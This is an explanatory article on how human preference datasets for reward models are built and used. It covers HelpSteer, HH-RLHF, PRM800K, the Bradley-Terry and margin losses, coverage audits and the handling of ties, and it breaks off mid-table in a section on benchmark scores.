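# Human-labelled datasets for training reward models: quality, coverage and cost

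## What a reward model learns from human judgements

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores AI outputs to predict how people would judge them. Developers build one because much of what they want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone, has no formula. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expect human feedback to help most with judgements that people make easily by intuition but that are hard to write as rules for a program. Annotators, the people who supply the judgements, usually read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert notes in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that this is easier than writing a good response. The reward model learns to reproduce the annotators' picks and can then score outputs that no person has read.

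Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate human-written answers. They then collect human rankings of different model outputs and train a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the developers adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, skipped the imitation stage but repeated the other two roughly every week, with fresh judgements of the newest policy's answers.

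A reward model can also improve answers without any change to the policy. In best-of-N, the developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Either way, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) write in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that the resulting system is "only as reliable as the reward model itself". The reward model in turn depends on its labels. It gets a general grasp of language from the pretrained model it starts from, but it learns from the labels which answers to score highly.

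### A preference pair and its loss

The most common training record is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the following example from its annotator guidelines.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | List four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, marking the items with lower-case letters from d |
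| Response 1, in outline | d. Planting trees; e. Growing algae; f. Creating green spaces; g. Promoting indoor plants |
| Response 2, in outline | D. Photosynthesis; E. Respiration; F. Exercise; G. Forestation |
| Label | Response 1 is much better (−3 on a scale from −3 to 3) |
| Written reason | Response 2 uses capital letters, has its facts about respiration wrong and does not fit the prompt coherently |

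Response 2 recommends exercise because it speeds up respiration, which in fact consumes oxygen.

Developers usually strip such a record down before training. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) note in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* that most recent reward models train only on binary comparisons, which leaves out the strength of the preference and the written reason. Response 2 lost on both form and fact, but the stripped record doesn't distinguish the two faults. A reward model can learn to weigh form and fact separately only if other pairs in the dataset differ in only one of them.

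The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects choices between two items to a score for each:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. To produce the scores, Wang and colleagues add one small layer to a language model, which converts its internal representation at the end of a response into a single number. Training then adjusts the whole model to make this loss small across the dataset:

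$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose a half-trained model gives Response 1 a score of 2.0 and Response 2 a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer Response 1 with probability 0.82. If the annotator chooses Response 1, the loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20 (using natural logarithms), and training pushes the scores a little further apart. If the annotator clicks Response 2 by mistake, the loss is −log 0.18 ≈ 1.70, and training pushes the scores towards each other. This push is about four and a half times as strong, because its size equals the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator didn't choose (0.82 instead of 0.18). A wrong label therefore pushes the scores hardest when the model had already ranked the pair correctly by a wide margin.

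The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no prediction, so the scores allow comparisons only between responses to the same prompt, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*. Their own reward models instead learn from annotators' ratings of each response, from 0 to 4, on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The model learns to predict these ratings by minimising the squared error.

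The loss also does not reflect how divided the annotators were. If five people judge a pair and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote produce identical records. Zhang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that standard reward models, including Bradley-Terry models, fail to distinguish unanimous judgements from split majority decisions.

When the formula fits, the difference between two responses' scores predicts how likely an annotator is to prefer one to the other. Bai and colleagues compared their reward models' predictions with annotators' choices. Models trained only on helpfulness judgements were very well calibrated, meaning that annotators preferred a response about as often as the models predicted. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements were slightly under-confident.

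This held for responses like those in the training data, but not elsewhere. In the worst failure that Bai and colleagues report, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant says it does not know and suggests a web search. The other response is a fluent account of the Electoral College with wrong numbers, and the reward models strongly preferred it. Bai and colleagues suspect that the fluent response was too unlike the training data, because researchers had written it and every response in training came from a language model. The labels may also have contributed. The team did not expect annotators to do much fact-checking and saw that they often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, so even a reward model that matched these annotators perfectly would reward some confident errors.

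### A solution with step labels

In mathematics, annotators can judge a response one step at a time. PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released at OpenAI, consists of such step labels. In one record, a language model tried to find the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. Its 16-step solution gave 320,000, but the right answer is 40,000.

| Step | Content, in brief | Label |
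|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the goal: the largest whole number that divides both | 0 (neutral) |
| 2 | Proposes to factor both numbers into primes and compare | 0 (neutral) |
| 3 | States that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | −1 (incorrect) |
| 4–16 | Factors 20!, takes the lowest shared powers, answers 320,000 | none |

The true factorisation is 2⁶ × 5⁵. The annotator stopped at the first error, as the task required, so the later steps have no labels. The record also includes ratings for four alternative versions of step 3 (three neutral, one incorrect) and the annotator's time, a little over four and a half minutes. A correct step that also advances the solution would get a +1.

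An outcome reward model learns to predict only whether a solution's final answer is right. A process reward model learns from step labels to predict whether each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the step probabilities, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. For example, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 is about 0.08. OpenAI's process reward model at the time gave the solution above a score of 0.011.

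An outcome label for the same solution would be just "incorrect", without showing that the error began in step 3. Outcome labels have the advantage that a program can assign them by comparing answers, but the program will also accept a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

### The main public datasets

Early preference datasets each covered a single task, such as summarising text. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, as the first generation of general-purpose datasets. NVIDIA later built the HelpSteer series. MultiPref collects several judgements of every pair of responses, and PRISM links each judgement to information about the person who made it.

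| Dataset | Year | Size | Kind of label | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | The more helpful, or more harmful, of two responses | Crowdworkers, mostly on Mechanical Turk |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | 161,443 messages, 461,292 ratings | Quality ratings, and rankings of replies | Over 13,500 volunteers |
| PRM800K | 2023 | About 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions | Positive, neutral or negative for each step | Annotators who passed a screening test |
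| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | 10,681 prompts with two responses each | Ratings from 0 to 4 on five attributes | About 1,000 people in the US, through a vendor |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 10,461 pairs from 5,323 prompts | Four preferences per pair, with strength | 227 people: crowdworkers and holders of relevant graduate degrees |
| PRISM | 2024 | 1,500 participants | Preferences in live conversations, linked to survey answers | English-speaking crowdworkers around the world |
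| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 pairs | Preference with strength, and a written reason | Over 6,400 people, including specialists |

The counts for MultiPref come from *ResponseRank* (2025), which used the dataset in its experiments; MultiPref's own creators are not the source.

The dataset sizes are counted in different units. PRM800K has the most labels, but they cover only 12,000 mathematics problems. OpenAssistant's messages include both sides of each conversation, and volunteers wrote nearly all of them, with only 8,576 generated by a machine. A reward model trained on its rankings therefore learns mostly from human prose, whereas one trained on HH-RLHF learns only from the output of Anthropic's models. HelpSteer2 also has a companion set of direct comparisons, for which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept 7,118 pairs after dropping those on which annotators disagreed widely or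 had no overall preference.

AI companies' private datasets are larger than the public ones, and outsiders know little about them. According to Wang, Dong and colleagues, Meta disclosed using over a million binary comparisons for Llama 2, at least six times as many as in HH-RLHF. For Llama 3 it reported 10 million samples, without separating preference data from examples for the model to imitate. Lambert calls collecting preference data the most opaque part of modern training, and names the HelpSteer datasets as the best public examples of human preference data with a documented method. Contracts with the vendors who hire annotators often restrict release of the data.

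### Human judgements in 2026

Automatic checks now do some of the work that annotators once did. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a program must pass a set of tests, a developer can reward the policy directly, without a model of human opinion. Lambert therefore assigns preferences to tasks with no right answer to check, such as choosing between two poems or two tones of voice. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose plot, pace and creativity a program can't readily verify.

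Many prompts call for both kinds of quality. In the oxygen example, a few lines of code could confirm that the item markers are lower-case. Lambert describes a way to make response pairs for such formatting instructions without annotators, by sampling one response with the instruction in the prompt and one without it, then using a program to confirm which complies. A person or an AI annotator (a language model that supplies labels in place of a person) still has to judge whether the four suggestions are useful and well explained.

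The evidence that leading companies still pay for human judgement is indirect. In 2025 Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were hiring human specialists to annotate data, directly or through vendors, even though they could have used the strongest models instead. This shows that the companies valued the work, but not how much of it went into reward models. Lambert adds that OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers side by side and asked them to choose. In 2026 Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, reached about 100 million dollars in annual revenue by selling such comparisons to businesses. However, Arena's customers are buying evaluation, and the votes may never be used to train a reward model.

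### Reliability, coverage and cost

How much a reward model can learn from these datasets depends on how reliable the labels are, what they cover and what they cost. A label is unreliable if it is wrong, or if a second annotator, or the same annotator a week later, would give a different one. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 students relabel 720 items from HH-RLHF, with two students per item, and the pairs agreed only moderately. Coverage is the range of prompts, responses, languages and people that the dataset represents. Cost limits how far a developer can improve reliability and coverage, because money spent on a second label for an old item can't be spent on labelling a new one.

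A small dataset can train a better reward model than a much larger one. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on four datasets and tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. The model scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs, 79.1% with OpenAssistant, and 73.9% with HH-RLHF, which has about sixteen times as many pairs as HelpSteer2. It scored 66.1% with the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response.

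Dataset size clearly did not decide the result. Reliability may have, but HelpSteer2 also drew its responses from stronger models than the older datasets did. RewardBench is also an imperfect measure. The NVIDIA team stopped using it in 2025, partly because superficial features of the text, such as the formatting of mathematical answers, could reveal which response was better.

Labelling HelpSteer2 took a lot of work. At least three people rated every response, and the vendor and researchers threw out about half of all the annotations. The annotators were fluent in English and had no expertise in programming, so the researchers narrowed the dataset's coverage by removing prompts that were in other languages or contained code. Wang and colleagues later covered both areas in HelpSteer3-Preference, which has 8,857 coding pairs and 8,063 pairs in languages other than English. They needed software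 engineers and fluent speakers of 13 languages to judge these pairs.

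## Choosing the prompts and responses to be judged

A reward model learns only from the items that annotators judge, so what it learns depends partly on how those items were chosen. Dataset developers find a source of prompts, discard unusable ones, decide how many of each kind to keep, and obtain responses. HelpSteer2 is a useful example because Wang and colleagues documented each of these choices.

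### How HelpSteer2 chose its items

Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a platform where ChatGPT users post their conversations. These are real requests, but only from people who chose to share them. The team added a small number of its own prompts for summarising documents, extracting facts and answering questions about a supplied text. Businesses often need such work, but ShareGPT users are less likely to post it.

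The researchers kept only the users' side of each conversation, because ChatGPT's replies might carry licence restrictions. Conversations with several turns, which make up about 29% of the dataset, were therefore missing their earlier replies. NVIDIA trained a 22-billion-parameter model to write replacements that would fit the user's next message. In one example, a user asks how to calm an acquaintance who is resigning, and then asks for a joke about resigning. The model's first reply suggests trying humour. Annotators judged only the final reply in each conversation.

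The team then used an automatic language detector to filter out non-English prompts and simple rules to filter out those containing code. Annotators also skipped any prompt that contained personal information or asked about the assistant itself, for example what licence applies to its outputs.

The team used a program to group the remaining prompts by similarity into about 1,000 topics, then sampled equally from each. If 5,000 users want a cover letter and 50 have a question about beekeeping, equal sampling might take ten prompts from each group. The reward model is then trained on more subjects, but the mix of prompts no longer matches what users ask for.

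A language model also scored each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, based on how many instructions and constraints it contained. When sampling prompts, the researchers gave level 5 twice the weight of each other level. On its own, this rule would draw a third of the prompts from level 5 and a sixth from each other level.

In HelpSteer2, the two responses to each prompt came from different sources. Several generations of NVIDIA's own models wrote 86% of the responses, the open model Mixtral 8x7B wrote 7.9%, and human writers wrote 5.9%. The original HelpSteer used a single model.

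The choice of response models affects what a reward model can learn from the labels. HelpSteer2's responses averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so incoherence seldom separated a good response from a bad one. The correlation between correctness and overall helpfulness rose to 0.94, from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues think factual accuracy mattered more because nearly every response was coherent. But the prompts also changed, from long business documents to short conversational requests, which may explain part of the rise.

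Developers might also worry that the two responses in a pair are too alike. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured this by converting each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the two lists. HH-RLHF, whose responses all came from one family of models, had many more near-alike pairs than UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels. Choosing only dissimilar pairs often helped their smallest reward model, which had 350 million parameters, but for models of a billion parameters or more it worked about as well as choosing at random. PRM800K used a different selection rule, favouring wrong solutions that the current version of its reward model rated highly.

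### What HelpSteer3-Preference added

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues returned to ShareGPT for the code and foreign-language prompts they had previously left out. They took the rest of the prompts from WildChat, a similar collection with about a million conversations, compared with ShareGPT's 90,000.

| Part | Pairs | Share of dataset | Prompt source | Most common languages within the part |
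|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | WildChat | English only |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) | 4,918 | 12.2% | WildChat | English only |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | ShareGPT | Python 38.2%, JavaScript/HTML/CSS 23.3%, C# 5.5% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | ShareGPT | Chinese 30.2%, Korean 10.4%, French and Spanish 10.1% each |

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers 14 programming languages (counting JavaScript, HTML and CSS as one) and 13 natural languages other than English. Each language's share depends mainly on how often it appeared in ShareGPT, whereas HelpSteer2 sampled topics equally. Proportional sampling reflects demand but leaves little evidence about the rarer languages. The dataset has about 2,400 Chinese pairs but only about 170 in Indonesian, and about 3,400 Python pairs but only about 90 for Bash, a language for running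 system commands. No pair combines a programming language with a natural language other than English, so the dataset has no programming questions in Korean, for example.

Seventeen models wrote the responses, ranging from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma to NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4, and the larger models wrote more of them. The researchers picked models that were popular in August 2024 and whose licences allowed commercial use. None of the models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The conversation preceding the final response averages 2,638 characters, up from 711 in the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference.

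### Gaps that selection leaves

The prompts are now old. ShareGPT's conversations end in April 2023 and WildChat's in April 2024, and annotators skipped any task that needed knowledge from after July 2024. Changes in what people ask as models improve are a bigger problem than outdated facts. In the multilingual part, annotators often found the two responses nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that users in early 2023 expected little of ChatGPT in other languages and asked simple questions, which most models could answer. But a different vendor hired these annotators and may have trained them to give milder judgements.

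Other gaps follow from the rules for skipping tasks. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the guidelines excluded:

- requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice
- requests for unsafe content, even within fiction
- answers of more than 2,000 words
- tasks that need the internet, files, images or the current date

The last two rules exclude most of the work of AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a file system to carry out long tasks. The dataset also limits the preceding conversation to 2,000 words. A reward model that uses this dataset is therefore trained on no examples of an agent choosing a sensible tool or recovering from a failed command.

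A reward model can do well on a topic that its training data wasn't designed to cover. HelpSteer2 was not designed to teach safety, yet a model trained on it scored 92.8% on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers refusing an unsafe request to complying with it. The same base model scored 81.2% when trained on HH-RLHF, which includes thousands of judgements about harmfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that helpful responses may also tend to be safe. The result is encouraging for clear-cut refusals, but it doesn't show that the model would handle a borderline medical question well.

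In other cases, a gap in the dataset may have made the policy worse. When the team used its HelpSteer2 reward model for reinforcement learning, the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, fell from 0.603 to 0.563. The researchers suspect that HelpSteer2 has too few multiple-choice questions to keep the policy's behaviour on them stable. They did not test this by adding such questions, and they note that other researchers saw a similar fall after reinforcement learning.

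The mix of tasks is uneven even among the prompts that remain. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a language model to sort the prompts of several open preference datasets into 12 categories. Requests for information made up 51% of the HelpSteer data they examined and 49% of UltraFeedback. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2–6% of the general datasets. Djuhera and colleagues also rated 35% of the HelpSteer prompts as average or worse in quality, often because the user had left out context or been vague about the goal. Removing such prompts would make the dataset cleaner, but if real users write vaguely, a reward model needs some training in judging replies to vague prompts.

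Adding more items of the same kind won't close these gaps. In one comparison by Shen and colleagues, a reward model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, scored higher on RewardBench than one trained on 140,000 examples from HH-RLHF.

### When the policy outgrows the labels

A dataset with well-chosen prompts can still go out of date within a single training run. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which may begin to write responses unlike any that annotators judged. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difficulty through the reward model's loss. The best reward model for the policy at stage $i$ is the one that minimises the average loss over pairs of responses written by that policy:

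$$\theta_i^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\pi_i}}\left[L(\theta)\right]$$

Here $L$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair, $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters, and $P_{\pi_i}$ is the distribution of pairs that policy $\pi_i$ produces. If all the labelled pairs come from the starting policy, $\pi_1$, even an unlimited number of them yields only $\theta_1^*$, but later stages need $\theta_2^*$, $\theta_3^*$ and so on.

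If a reward model could represent human judgement perfectly, the best fit would be the same for every set of responses. In practice, reward models only approximate human judgement, and an approximation that suits one set of responses may fail on another. For example, annotators might prefer longer answers up to 600 words and dislike anything beyond that, while the reward model can learn only a straight-line relation between length and quality. If the policy initially writes 100 to 400 words, the best line for its answers slopes upwards. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards 1,500 words, where the best line would slope downwards. A million extra labels on short answers wouldn't correct the slope, but a few hundred on long answers would show the developer that it was wrong.

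Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but they still have to extrapolate how people would judge kinds of responses that are missing from their training data.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

The usual remedy is to have annotators judge responses from the current policy, retrain the reward model and repeat. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week in 2022. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta also collected comparisons in batches as its chat model improved.

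A more recent paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's social chatbots, the AI characters that users talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The versions were developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Annotators read a conversation and chose the more engaging of two replies. The team kept adding new batches of these comparisons and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far. The table gives the percentage of pairs in each batch for which a reward model agreed with the annotator. Guessing would score 50%.

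| Reward model trained on data up to | Batch of 23 Sept 2024 | Batch of 18 Oct | Batch of 18 Nov | Batch of 29 Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Sept 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 Oct | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 Nov | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 Dec | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on a batch dated 25 days later. Adding the new batch restored the accuracy each time, and the older data did no visible harm, since the December model did at least as well on the September pairs as the September model had. Nie and colleagues credit this partly to keeping the annotation guidelines nearly constant. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves instead of reading finished conversations, the September model scored only 50–51% on later batches.

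Changes in the policy probably explain only part of these drops. The prompts came from new user traffic, the product was gaining features such as image generation, and the replies came from a pool of models and from rewritten versions. The figures therefore show how quickly a reward model can go out of date in a changing product, but they don't isolate the effect of training the policy. Engagement also differs from helpfulness, since a reply can keep someone chatting without being accurate or good for them.

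Version 12 shows what happens when a policy's replies differ too much from those the reward model was trained on. The reward model scored the new policy's replies higher than its predecessor's on 70.7% of user prompts, well above the usual 50–65%. In a week-long test with real users, however, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%.

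Fresh prompts, like fresh responses, can help. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, one with prompts from the latest version's traffic and one with prompts from earlier versions. Depth of engagement was 10.6% higher for the copy trained with recent prompts.

Automated methods can reduce the work of keeping responses current as the policy changes. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), each round updates the reward model with pairs that compare the new policy's answers with the previous policy's. However, this adds new information about human preferences only if people judge the pairs. A fixed public dataset does contain human judgements, but they apply to responses from the models available when it was built.

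### A coverage audit

Before using a public dataset, a developer can check how well it matches the intended use. The example below compares HelpSteer3-Preference with the needs of an imaginary coding assistant for Polish programmers.

| What to compare | HelpSteer3-Preference | The assistant (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 21.9% code | 90% code |
| Natural language | About 180 Polish pairs, none of them about code | 80% of prompts in Polish |
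| Programming language | About 100 pairs for Rust | Half of all requests concern Rust |
| Length of preceding text | 3,343 characters on average in the code part | 40,000 characters in a typical session |
| Response source | 17 models from 2024 | One model from 2026 |
| Tools | Excluded by the guidelines | Opens and edits files in most sessions |

To build such a table, the developer draws perhaps 1,000 recent prompts at random from the intended use, with users' permission, and the same number from the dataset. The same language model should label both samples for task, language and difficulty, so that any errors affect both alike. Djuhera and colleagues' categories are a reasonable start. A person should then check about 100 of the labels. When Wang and colleagues asked a model to name the programming language a prompt required, it sometimes named a software framework such as Flask instead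 of Python.

Counts matter as well as percentages, because 2% may be enough to learn from in a large dataset but too little in a small one. The developer should compare the whole distribution of conversation lengths, since a few very long conversations can inflate the average. If the policy will produce answers that differ only slightly, the developer can use Shen and colleagues' similarity measure to check whether the dataset contains pairs that are equally close.

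The most direct check is to have annotators judge about 200 pairs written by the current policy, and to compare the reward model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on held-out pairs from the dataset. With 200 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, small enough to reveal a drop like the one Meta saw. If accuracy falls, a second annotator should judge the same pairs, since the new pairs may be harder for people too.

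An audit is most useful when it leads to targeted data collection. Nie and colleagues found that their chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English, and that the reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. They collected extra Hindi comparisons to correct the reward model and added Hindi examples to the policy's training data. On a deliberately difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

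## Choosing what annotators record

Training can use only what annotators record on the form they fill in for each pair of responses. The table shows six kinds of label for the oxygen example, in which Response 2 used capital letters and got the facts about respiration wrong. The table's ratings and criteria are illustrative.

| Form | Record for the oxygen pair | What it keeps | Error it invites |
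|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Response 1 | Which response won | A near tie looks the same as a clear win |
| Graded preference | Response 1 is much better | Winner and strength | Annotators differ over what "much" means |
| Separate ratings | 4 and 1 out of 4 | How good each response is on its own | Annotators use the scale differently, and small differences vanish |
| Several attributes | Correctness 4 and 1, coherence 4 and 3 | Where a response falls short | A general impression colours every rating |
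| Written reason | "Response 2 has incorrect facts" | Reasons that annotators can put into words | Annotators leave out influences they don't notice |
| List of criteria | Lower-case markers: yes, no. Four items: yes, yes | Which requirements each response met | Graders miss qualities that the list's author didn't foresee |

### Ratings and comparisons

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had annotators rate each response separately, partly to limit the workload. Rating four responses to a prompt takes four judgements, while comparing every pair takes six. For ten responses, the numbers are 10 and 45.

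HelpSteer's annotators also rated verbosity separately from helpfulness, because longer answers tend to be more helpful and a reward model that sees only winners and losers may learn to reward length itself. In HelpSteer2 the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.06, so annotators did treat them as different things. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, which means that either rating accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. The ratings alone can't show whether factual errors determine how helpful a response is, or whether annotators who like a response rate it higher on everything, which is known as a halo effect.

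Ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale. HelpSteer's annotators rated each response separately. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had each annotator rate both responses to a prompt in sequence, so that the scores would better reflect the difference between the responses.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the trade-off between ratings and comparisons on Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts rated paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brush technique, and also compared pairs of the same paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more closely with each other when derived from comparisons than from ratings (0.795 against 0.697 on a scale from 0 to 1). The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of each.

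However, comparisons don't provide a fixed scale. Two standard methods of converting them into scores from 1 to 5 produced scores that differed by 0.28 points on average. The difference fell to 0.16 when the researchers used paintings with closely matching ratings as reference points.

### Both kinds of label on the same responses

HelpSteer2-Preference allows a similar comparison for chatbot responses. Annotators first rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then wrote a reason and chose one of seven options. Six of the options name a winner and the strength of the preference:

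| Strength of preference | Value if Response 1 wins | Value if Response 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | −1 | 1 |
| Better | −2 | 2 |
| Much better | −3 | 3 |

The seventh option, with the value −100, is that neither response is valid.

The vendor had three to five people annotate each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar preferences, averaged them and rounded the result. The overall preference could therefore be 0, although no annotator could choose 0.

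The overall preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. This is less surprising because annotators made both judgements in the same sitting and could keep them consistent.

Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one response. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons capture differences too fine for a five-point scale. But the figure probably overstates how often people saw a difference in quality that the ratings missed, because some consistent preferences would appear even between equally good responses. If three annotators choose at random between the two "slightly better" options, all three will agree a quarter of the time. If five do, at least three will always agree, and the researchers keep the three most similar labels. The guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter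 answer when everything else was tied, which would make them agree more often.

### Ties and "neither is valid"

The NVIDIA team left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder for small differences. This works if there is a difference to find, but some annotators evidently found none, because they wrote that the two responses were equal even though they had to pick one.

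*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forced choices distort how strongly the reward model thinks people prefer one response. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 30 see no difference. If those 30 choose at random, the dataset will contain about 75 votes for A and 25 for B. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a score gap of log(75/25) ≈ 1.10. One extension of the model allows for ties with an extra parameter, θ, which is at least 1 and grows with the share of ties:

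$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Swapping the two scores gives the probability for B, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. Fitting this model to the original 60, 10 and 30 votes gives θ ≈ 2.45 and a gap of 1.30. Forcing a choice kept the order of the responses but shrank the gap by about 15%.

This calculation assumes that indifferent annotators choose at random. If they follow a rule, such as preferring the shorter answer, the reward model learns that rule. This may suit a developer who wants brief answers, but their labels aren't evidence that users prefer brief answers.

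*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that annotation guidelines usually exclude ties, which has probably made the data fit the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions more closely. At the time, no substantial preference dataset had labelled ties that could be used to test models that allow them.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of samples had an overall preference of 0. After the researchers removed pairs with wide disagreement, a 0 could arise only from slight preferences in opposite directions, such as −1, −1 and 1. These annotators may have been indifferent, or they may have had slightly different tastes. A tie option would have helped separate the two cases. The researchers left all of these pairs out of training.

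The option "neither is valid" is for pairs in which both responses fail badly. In the guidelines' example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The responses are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. If annotators had to choose one, their choice would train the reward model to score one wrong time above the other.

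Letting annotators reject both responses has a drawback, because the developer then discards the judgement. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed a pair if even one annotator had rejected both responses. The reward model is therefore trained on few prompts where both models failed, although a policy in training will produce such failures too. Annotators could have preserved this information by rating each response separately and giving both a 0.

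### Using the strength of a preference

The regular Bradley-Terry loss ignores whether an annotator chose "slightly better" or "much better". Two variants use this strength, m, which is 1, 2 or 3. Meta introduced the margin loss for Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss. With Δ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the three losses are:

$$L_{\text{regular}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

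$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The half-trained model from the oxygen example scored Response 1 at 2.0 and Response 2 at 0.5. The annotator chose "much better", so Δ is 1.5 and m is 3. The regular loss is −log σ(1.5) ≈ 0.20, the margin loss is −log σ(−1.5) ≈ 1.70, and the scaled loss is 3 × 0.20 ≈ 0.60. The table also shows what would happen with a weaker label, or if the annotator had clicked the wrong response.

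| Annotator's label | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 is much better | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.60 |
| Response 1 is slightly better | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Response 2 is much better (a mistake) | 1.70 | 4.51 | 5.10 |
| Response 2 is slightly better (a mistake) | 1.70 | 2.58 | 1.70 |

The margin loss is high for the correct "much better" label because the gap of 1.5 is well short of 3. This loss is based on the assumption that "much better" should mean a gap of about three units, but the annotators' task doesn't define such a unit. The scaled loss has the same effect as including the pair three times. Wang and colleagues expect labelling errors to do less harm with this loss, because people make more mistakes on slight preferences, which count for less. But when someone clicks "much better" for the wrong response, the scaled loss is the highest of the three.

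Scaling also changes what the reward model predicts. Suppose that, across many similar pairs, 60% of annotators find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. The regular loss fits a probability of 60% for A. The scaled loss gives A a total weight of 0.6 × 1 and B 0.4 × 3, so it fits a probability of 33% for A. The reward model would favour B, which most annotators ranked lower. A developer may want this if strong dislike matters more than a narrow majority, but the scores no longer predict how many people prefer each response.

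### What the benchmark scores can decide

Wang and colleagues trained the same model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, in each of these ways and tested it on RewardBench.

| Training method | Labels used | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Bradley-Terry | Preference direction | 91.5 |
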